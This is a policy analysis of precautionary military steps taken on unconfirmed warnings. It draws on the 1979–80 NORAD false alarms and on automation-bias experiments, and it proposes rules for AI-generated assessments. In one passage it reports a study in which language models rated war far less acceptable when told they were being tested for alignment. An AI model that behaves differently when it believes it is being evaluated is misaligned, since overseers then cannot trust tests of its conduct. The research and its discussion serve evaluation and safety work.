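Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how 9,000 adults in nine countries responded to advice. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received a recommendation, which was sometimes wrong, from an adviser described as either an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. People with a little knowledge of AI were more likely to over-rely on it than people with a lot.

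In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment with 236 West Point cadets. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also university-educated and no older than 25.

| Outcome, easier rounds with AI advice | Cadets (516 trials) | Matched public (1,592 trials) |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Rejected correct advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

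These percentages include trials in which the advice was correct, so they understate the risk from a wrong recommendation. Kahn and colleagues estimate that when the advice was wrong, 8% of the cadets and 18% of the public followed it. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for the cadets' better performance in the practice rounds.

Even an 8% error rate could matter if many headquarters saw the same mistaken assessment. If ten commands each had an 8% chance of acting on it, and decided independently, the chance that at least one would act is 57%. During the false warning of 3 June 1980, only the Pacific Command launched its aircraft. A low error rate among individuals is therefore only partly reassuring, although the 8% comes from a ten-second exercise and would not carry over exactly.

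The high rate of rejection suggests a different danger, that headquarters officers who distrust an AI system might ignore a real warning or a correct report that there is no threat. In 1988 the crew of the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner after overriding a combat system that had correctly identified it as civilian. However, the experiment counted everyone who kept a wrong answer as rejecting the advice, including people who were simply confident in their own judgement.

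Cadets changed their answer 8.5% of the time when they were told that the adviser had undergone extensive testing, but only 4.6% of the time when they were told that it was still in testing. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made almost no difference. The effect of the testing label suggests that officers would pay attention to a warning that an assessment is unconfirmed, although a label about an adviser is different from one about a single output.

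Kahn and colleagues also note that procedures can cause harm even if individuals judge well. If an organisation writes rules that require staff to trust an AI system more than its accuracy warrants, the organisation is at fault. SAC's rules for sounding the klaxon in 1980 had a similar flaw.

### How far the results carry

| Experiment | Who decided | Number of decisions | Nearest choice to a protective step |
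|---|---|---|---|
| Payne | 3 models | About 650 | Exercises or deploying forces |
| Jensen and colleagues | 8 models | About 380,000 | Threatening conventional force |
| Kahn and colleagues | 236 cadets | 2,360 | None |

The menus offer no cautious response to a threat between doing nothing and frightening the other side, which probably makes the models look more aggressive than they would with a full set of options. Payne's scoring also tends to make them look more aggressive.

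Being tested may push models' answers the other way. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models to rate from 0 to 100 how willing they were to start a war. Each model rated 32 combinations of conditions, such as a high or low chance of success and many or few civilian victims, ten times with an ordinary prompt and ten times with the added sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values". That sentence cut the average rating from 20.7 to 7.3, and the rating fell for all 20 models. The chance of success had the largest effect for 17 models with the ordinary prompt, but civilian victims had the largest effect for 12 with the added sentence.

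Chupilkin does not claim that the models were deceptive, and the sentence is much blunter than anything a real evaluation would need to include. The result still makes it hard to predict from a test how a model would behave in a headquarters. If a defence ministry announced its test and found a system restrained, it might have learned mostly how the system responds to the announcement.

A model told to act as the leader of an imaginary superpower may also be imitating the leaders in strategic fiction and Cold War literature. None of these simulations tested the different task of summarising intelligence reports. The models Payne and Jensen tested also became dated quickly, and Chupilkin was already testing GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash in August 2026. The exact percentages are out of date, but the sensitivity to wording and deadlines has appeared in several generations of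 models.

Human participants had nothing at stake either. The cadets earned a few bonus points for finishing, and misidentifying an aircraft harmed nobody. Real danger could make officers defer to the machine or, as on the *Vincennes*, override it. The study also covered only people who acted on wrong advice, so it could not measure how often someone relaxes because an AI system has failed to raise an alarm.

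### The experiment that is missing

None of these experiments isolates protective steps taken in response to unconfirmed AI output, and no other published experiment is known to do so. Governments may have run classified exercises of this kind.

A suitable experiment would put small teams of serving officers in a mock command post during a tense week. Each team would receive an assessment that an attack may be coming, and the researchers would vary three things at random:

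- whether an AI system or a human analyst produced the assessment
- whether a second source has confirmed it, has not, or only seems to have because it used the same data
- whether the threat is missiles in flight or a plan to attack within weeks

The teams could wait, ask for more evidence, send crews to their aircraft, launch command posts or spread out the bombers. To avoid repeating the problem with Payne's game, the scoring would have to penalize both losing the bombers in a real attack and provoking a needless war.

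If 10% of teams would launch aircraft on an unconfirmed human assessment and 20% on an identical one from an AI system, detecting the difference at the usual statistical standards would take about 200 team decisions for each type of assessment. That is feasible, since the West Point study collected 2,360 decisions from volunteers in a single course, but serving officers are harder to recruit and teams make fewer decisions than individuals.

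A second set of teams would play the adversary. They would see only the detectable signs of the first set's actions, such as radio traffic or aircraft on radar, then estimate the chance of attack and choose a response. Some of these signs should come from teams ordered to attack, to test whether the adversary can tell attack preparations from precautions. This half of the experiment would give a direct estimate of how strongly one side reacts to the other's precautions, which the Cold War record could not provide.

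Language models could then do the same exercise. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) used this approach with four geopolitical simulations that university students had already played. If the models' choices matched the officers', researchers could run thousands of variations cheaply. If not, simulations like Payne's would be a poor guide to what a headquarters would do.

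## Rules that make precautionary steps safer

Until someone tests how officers act on unconfirmed AI assessments, the best guide to safer rules is the changes American commanders made after false alarms. Most of these changes were inexpensive, but some failed the first time they were needed.

### What changed in 1980

The table covers the changes that affected protective steps. The second and third columns are inferences from the events of 1979 and 1980.

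| Change | Effect it would have had on the earlier alarms | Cost if an attack is real |
|---|---|---|
| SAC checks NORAD's data against the sensors' own | Crews stay in their barracks on 3 and 6 June | Seconds, if the sensors and lines work |
| Permanent voice link between command posts | Small on its own | Almost none |
| NORAD's commander must find that the country is under attack before anyone goes beyond basic precautions | Pacific Command's aircraft stays down on 3 June, if a take-off counts as more than basic | Command aircraft may still be on the ground when a submarine missile lands |
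| Review of the rules for launching fighters and command aircraft | Perhaps no fighters in November 1979 | A later take-off |
| Testing moves to a separate site | No alarm in November 1979 | None |

Hart and Goldwater described SAC's new rule as an interim one that applied "under most conditions". Budura, who logged the June events for NORAD, recorded a stricter version in *3/6 June False Indications*, under which SAC would not change its posture until NORAD reported medium or high confidence in its own system. He also listed direct sensor data as a condition. If SAC had needed both, its crews would have stayed in their barracks during an attack that began by knocking out NORAD, even if satellites were detecting launches. SAC is unlikely to have accepted that, so either condition was probably enough.

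The Joint Chiefs applied the same idea to the other commands. On 12 June, and again on 27 June, they told commanders not to raise readiness or move forces on computer-generated warnings unless data straight from the sensors confirmed the threat. The Joint Staff's director of operations also went through the procedures by telephone on 13 June with SAC, the Atlantic, Pacific and European commands, and others, according to a report to Brown from Gerald Dinneen, the Pentagon official in charge of command systems. The Pacific Command needed this most because it had launched an aircraft in response to the opening of a conference.

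The rule of checking the sensors would not have stopped SAC from raising its readiness in March 1980, as Odom recorded it did, because Soviet submarines had fired missiles and the sensors would have confirmed the launches. A sensor check exposes a faulty computer, but not a test launch that officers misread. GAO warned in 1981 that false indications of launches could happen again, because nobody can build a system that covers every exception.

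In a real attack the check takes only seconds if the equipment works. But an enemy could disable the satellites or their ground stations first, and an officer could then mistake a blank display for evidence that there is no attack. He has to know both what the sensors show and whether they are working. This is presumably why Budura's version includes a request for NORAD's confidence in its system.

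In *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*, Brzezinski told Carter that the voice link, called "Voice Tell" in the fact sheet he forwarded, would permit "even more prompt override" of false data. But no rule yet required officers to use it before acting, and it did not stop SAC from sounding its klaxon again a day or two later.

#### Who had to decide

According to the Pentagon's fact sheet on the June alarms, which the National Security Archive summarises, NORAD's commander was responsible for deciding on anything beyond basic precautionary measures. Starting engines was surely a basic measure. It is less clear whether launching a command aircraft was, and the rule matters most for that step. On Marsh's timetable, an aircraft that waited for the commander's verdict on a submarine attack might have six minutes left to escape, or none.

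Senators Hart and Goldwater wanted the officers who judge whether an attack is under way to stay separate from those who respond to it. SAC had by then taken over managing the warning sensors, so the separation depended on NORAD keeping control of how to interpret the sensor data. The senators found nobody who disagreed, but admitted that hardly anyone had studied the question formally.

The review of launch rules seems to have achieved less. In the November 1979 report that Odom passed on, Brown told Carter that officials were clarifying when fighters and command aircraft should take off. No fighters flew in June, but this didn't test any new rule for them because NORAD's screens were clear. In March, the President's aircraft began to roll in the same minute that a conference opened. On 3 June, seven months after the review began, its crew again prepared to launch automatically, so the aircraft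 could still start moving without anyone deciding that it should.

#### Keeping test data out

Brown also assured Carter in November that the same mistake could not happen again, because nobody could now connect the test computer to the main system without warning everyone concerned. The following March, test data was mistaken for real data twice, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980). On 5 March, during trials of a radar site that was not yet in service, a computer took a simulated missile for a real one. On 6 March, someone at a satellite ground station in Australia set a switch wrongly. In its account, the military blamed the operator, while a Pentagon memorandum written the same day attributed the error to the instructions he had received from Colorado.

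The 6 March mistake caused no confusion. All the participants had received 72 hours' notice of the test, lights in NORAD's command centre showed that it was running, and the posts were already talking on a shared voice line. These precautions helped officers recognise the false data, though they did not prevent it. No forces moved on either day.

NORAD later moved its testing to a separate site, at a cost GAO put at $16 million. NORAD staff had asked for an isolated test computer before the November alarm, but their superiors had refused for lack of funds.

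NORAD also stopped sending line checks that looked like attack messages with zeros in them, and its commander began releasing every outgoing warning himself. These changes probably would have stopped the June alarms at their source. Requiring the commander's release also put one more person between a northern radar and SAC, although SAC still received the satellite data directly.

In the Department of Defense memorandum of 7 June, Brown explained that NORAD had temporarily switched to a backup computer with different hardware and software, and that all the command centres would now receive the same information. As a result, NORAD's staff lost some of the displays that helped them assess an attack in detail, and officers elsewhere would no longer see mismatched numbers, a clue that had helped them on 3 June.

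### Forces that can wait

Better checks reduce the number of mistaken alerts, but commanders will still want to move vulnerable forces on a doubtful warning. In *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies*, Odom argued in June 1980 for dealing with that vulnerability. He compared the American war plan with the German and Russian plans of 1914, which nobody could reverse once they had begun. He wanted forces and leaders able to ride out a very large attack and then respond at a time of the President's choosing, "not in the five or ten minutes provided by NORAD". He also wanted an outside commission to review the alarms, rather than SAC and the Joint Chiefs alone.

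Missile submarines at sea already met part of his standard. They can survive a strike without warning, so their crews don't need to react to a false alarm. Defence24's *Global Thunder 27* (2026) also cites survival as the reason for the American mix of submarines, bombers and land-based missiles, which makes it less likely that one strike could destroy them all. But submarines also need orders, and Odom doubted that the country's leaders and their communications would survive a Soviet strike aimed at them.

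SAC's earlier airborne alert also avoided the problem, but it led to accidents. A B-52 carrying four hydrogen bombs collided with its tanker over Spain in 1966, and another crashed in Greenland in 1968, after which SAC ended the flights. An unarmed command aircraft can offer much of the same benefit without the risk of a nuclear weapons accident. SAC already kept one in the air around the clock in 1980, so the Pacific Command's hurried launch may have added little. Keeping such aircraft in the air permanently takes fuel and crews, but foreign listeners get used to continuous flights.

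Dispersal, or spreading bombers over more airfields, lets the whole force take off sooner. If twelve bombers share one base and take off 15 seconds apart, the last leaves 2 minutes and 45 seconds after the first. With four at each of three bases, the last leaves after 45 seconds. That saves two minutes, about as long as SAC's staff took to raise the alarm in June and long enough to telephone NORAD. The Air Force has to pay for guards, mechanics and weapons storage at more sites. It also has to disperse the bombers in peacetime, because dispersing them after a warning is one of the most visible precautions.

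### Lower readiness, and raising it again

The simplest way to prevent a hasty alert is to keep no forces standing by. President George H. W. Bush took American bombers off ground alert in September 1991, and they have apparently stayed off since, with their nuclear weapons in storage. A false warning today would therefore not send crews running to armed aircraft. In 2023, however, a commission appointed by Congress recommended planning to put some future bombers back on continuous alert.

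Land-based missiles are still ready to launch within minutes. According to the National Security Archive, critics of this posture argue that a false warning is more likely to cause an accidental war when missiles can be launched almost at once. Their argument doesn't depend on the doubtful claim, made by Kimball (2019) of the Arms Control Association and others, that the bombers and missiles went on full alert in November 1979. A president could have launched the missiles without that alert.

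The main objection to keeping forces at low readiness is that a government would want to raise their readiness in a crisis, when it would be most dangerous for an adversary to see this happening. In its 2010 Nuclear Posture Review, the Obama administration considered lowering missile alert rates but decided against it, partly because an enemy might attack before the forces were ready again.

Rough arithmetic shows that this objection is strong if the other side thinks harmless alerts are rare. Suppose that bombers on ground alert start their engines on two false warnings a year, while bombers off alert ignore those warnings but have to load weapons in one serious crisis every ten years. Over a decade, lower readiness then replaces twenty small alerts with one large one. In the earlier example of a Soviet analyst, each alert in quiet times raised his suspicion of an attack by about 0.9 percentage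 points, or 18 points for twenty alerts. An alert in a crisis raised it by 78 points if he thought harmless alerts were rare, but by only 14 if he expected nervous commanders to take precautions.

On these figures, lower readiness is slightly safer if the adversary expects precautions in a crisis and much more dangerous if it doesn't. Moscow may have noticed hardly any of the small alerts, which would strengthen the objection. But governments also raise the readiness of forces already on alert, as the United States did in 1973, so high readiness does not prevent a crisis alert.

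The objection is more convincing for bombers than for missiles in silos. Starting a bomber's engines on a false warning does little damage, so preventing it gains little, and loading nuclear weapons onto bombers takes hours, during which satellites can observe the work. Lower readiness makes it harder to launch a missile by mistake, which would be a catastrophe. Submarines at sea also weaken the incentive to strike before the missiles are ready, since an attacker would still face retaliation. A schedule for raising readiness in small, announced stages, like the one Schelling wanted for standing down, might also answer part of the objection.

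### Ranking steps by what an adversary can see

Commanders in 1980 had rules about which steps a warning triggered, but the rules did not account for how each step would look to other countries. The takeoff of the Pacific Command's aircraft was one of the most visible steps, yet it was based on some of the weakest evidence. In the table, steps that are easier to detect require better evidence. This ranking is an inference from the alarms, and no military has published rules in this form.

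| Step | What an adversary could detect | Evidence needed first | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crews board | Almost nothing | Any warning, after a look at the sensors' own data | Five minutes after NORAD's denial |
| Engines start | Noise and heat at the base | Sensors that show missiles, or sensors that have failed | Five minutes after NORAD's denial |
| Fighters or command aircraft take off | Radio traffic and radar tracks | Sensors that show missiles, and an order from a named officer | Recall on NORAD's denial |
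| Bombers spread out | New aircraft at other airfields, for weeks | A source independent of the first warning | After a week, unless a more senior officer renews it |

This ranking would still let a command aircraft take off before radar had confirmed the satellite's report, so it gives up less protection than a rule that makes the aircraft wait for NORAD's commander. It would also have kept every aircraft on the ground in November 1979, when the satellites detected no missiles.

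An expiry time would have made little difference to SAC. On 6 June its crews waited more than 13 minutes after NORAD's denial, and a five-minute limit would have released them about eight minutes sooner. The Pacific Command's flight would have been hours shorter. Expiry helps most with slow threats, where no event shows a commander that the danger has passed. In the earlier example, there was a 20% chance of attack, spread evenly over 30 days. If keeping the bombers dispersed is worthwhile only while that chance exceeds 9%, as the decision rule implies for a step with a cost of 1,000, they should return to base after 18 quiet days.

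A fixed end date also protects the officer who ends the step. He can follow the rule and let the precaution lapse, without having to overrule a warning that is still on his screen. However, an enemy who learned the date could delay an attack until then. Renewing some precautions at irregular intervals would make the date less useful to an attacker.

#### Telling the adversary

Washington took three weeks to answer Brezhnev's complaint in 1979 and did not explain the aircraft. In a 1971 agreement, the American and Soviet governments had promised to notify each other immediately if their warning systems detected unidentified objects or signs of interference that could create a risk of nuclear war. A fault in NORAD's computers was arguably neither an unidentified object nor interference, so the agreement may not have covered the alarms that most needed explaining.

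A useful message would have to contain something the other side could check. If Washington had said that ten fighters had taken off on a false computer warning and would land within a few minutes, Soviet radio listeners could have heard whether they did. Sending such a message means admitting a fault in the warning system, which governments dislike doing. Officers also can't send it until they know the warning is false, so it can't help during the first few minutes.

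Planned activity is easier to explain. US Strategic Command announced its yearly nuclear exercise, Global Thunder, on the day it began, 22 October 2026, and told the public to expect more activity. Five days later, US European Command said that people might notice more bombers and support aircraft, and that the exercise was not a response to any nation or current event, according to IBTimes UK's *US Forces Rehearse Nuclear Crisis Response With E-6B 'Doomsday Planes' and B-52s*. By then, people had tracked B-52s flying north from North Dakota into Canada. The announcement gives foreign analysts a harmless explanation for such flights, but a suspicious analyst may remember that Soviet officials in 1983 feared an attack under cover of an exercise.

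### Rules for steps prompted by AI

Most of the 1980 changes have a counterpart for AI. The versions here are inferences from the false alarms.

#### Label unconfirmed output

In the test on 6 March 1980, officers had advance notice and warning lights, so false data on their screens did not fool them. An AI assessment could carry a similar label showing which sources it used and whether an independent source had confirmed it. The West Point cadets' response to labels about testing suggests that officers would pay some attention to it.

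An assessment labeled "unconfirmed" has to keep that label wherever anyone copies it, so that software does not later count a copy as new evidence. Labels also lose their effect on officers if every output carries the same one, so staff have to check assessments regularly and change the label when they finish.

#### Require a source that is not AI before any visible step

This rule applies the Joint Chiefs' rule of June 1980 to AI software instead of NORAD's computer. A photograph that an analyst has examined personally would count as independent confirmation, as would a sensor whose readings reach the officer without passing through the AI, but a second model working from the same images would not.

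For missiles in flight, the rule would let crews board and start engines while officers looked at the direct data. For an assessment of intentions, the check might take hours, but a delay of that length adds little risk. Suppose again that there is a 20% chance of attack, spread evenly over 30 days, and that checking takes six hours. The chance that the attack comes during the check is 1 in 600. On the scale used for the decision rule, where losing the bombers is a harm of 10,000, the expected harm from waiting is about 17. The expected harm from acting at once is 80% of the harm of a needless alert, since 80% of such warnings are false. Waiting is therefore better if the harm of a needless alert is more than about 21, assuming the check gives the right answer. The harm of a large, visible dispersal is almost certainly greater than that.

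If an adversary's intentions cannot be confirmed, the rule would forbid visible steps based on an AI judgement alone. A commander could still take precautions that nobody abroad can see, such as cancelling leave or repairing aircraft sooner. The rule also depends on armed forces continuing to pay for direct sensor lines and analysts after the software seems to have made them unnecessary. Such spending can be refused before an accident shows the need for it, as NORAD's request for a test computer was.

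#### Do not count the adversary's reaction as confirmation

When one side takes a precautionary step that the other can see, its analysts should not count the other side's next moves as evidence of an attack until someone who knows about the step has judged whether they are a reaction to it. Otherwise, the analysts can mistake a reaction to their own side's step for confirmation of the warning. The drawback is that a real attacker could disguise its preparations as a nervous reaction.

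Analysts can reduce that risk by looking for moves that fear alone would not explain. A frightened government has good reason to hide its missile launchers, but less reason to bring fuel and field hospitals up to a border. This distinction is imperfect because many preparations serve defence and attack equally well, but it uses more of the evidence than counting every reaction or ignoring them all.

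#### Record who ordered what

The surviving accounts of the November 1979 false warning do not name the officer who sent up the President's aircraft. When an AI assessment prompts a precautionary step, the log should include the assessment as the officer saw it, the other evidence he had, the order he gave and when the step ended. Investigators need the saved assessment because a model may give a different answer when they repeat the question, as Jensen's team found.

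The same log would give analysts the record of their own country's movements that they need to discount an adversary's reaction to those movements. Officials could also use it to explain a step to other governments within minutes, without first having to work out what had happened.

The United States and China may soon have a channel for explaining precautionary steps to each other. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a US–China channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). To help with precautionary alerts, the channel would have to cover military steps taken on AI advice, including cases where the software worked as designed but was wrong. Duty officers would also need to be able to use it at night without waiting for ministers. Even a fast channel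 would be too slow for an engine start as short as SAC's, so it would mainly serve steps that last for hours or weeks.
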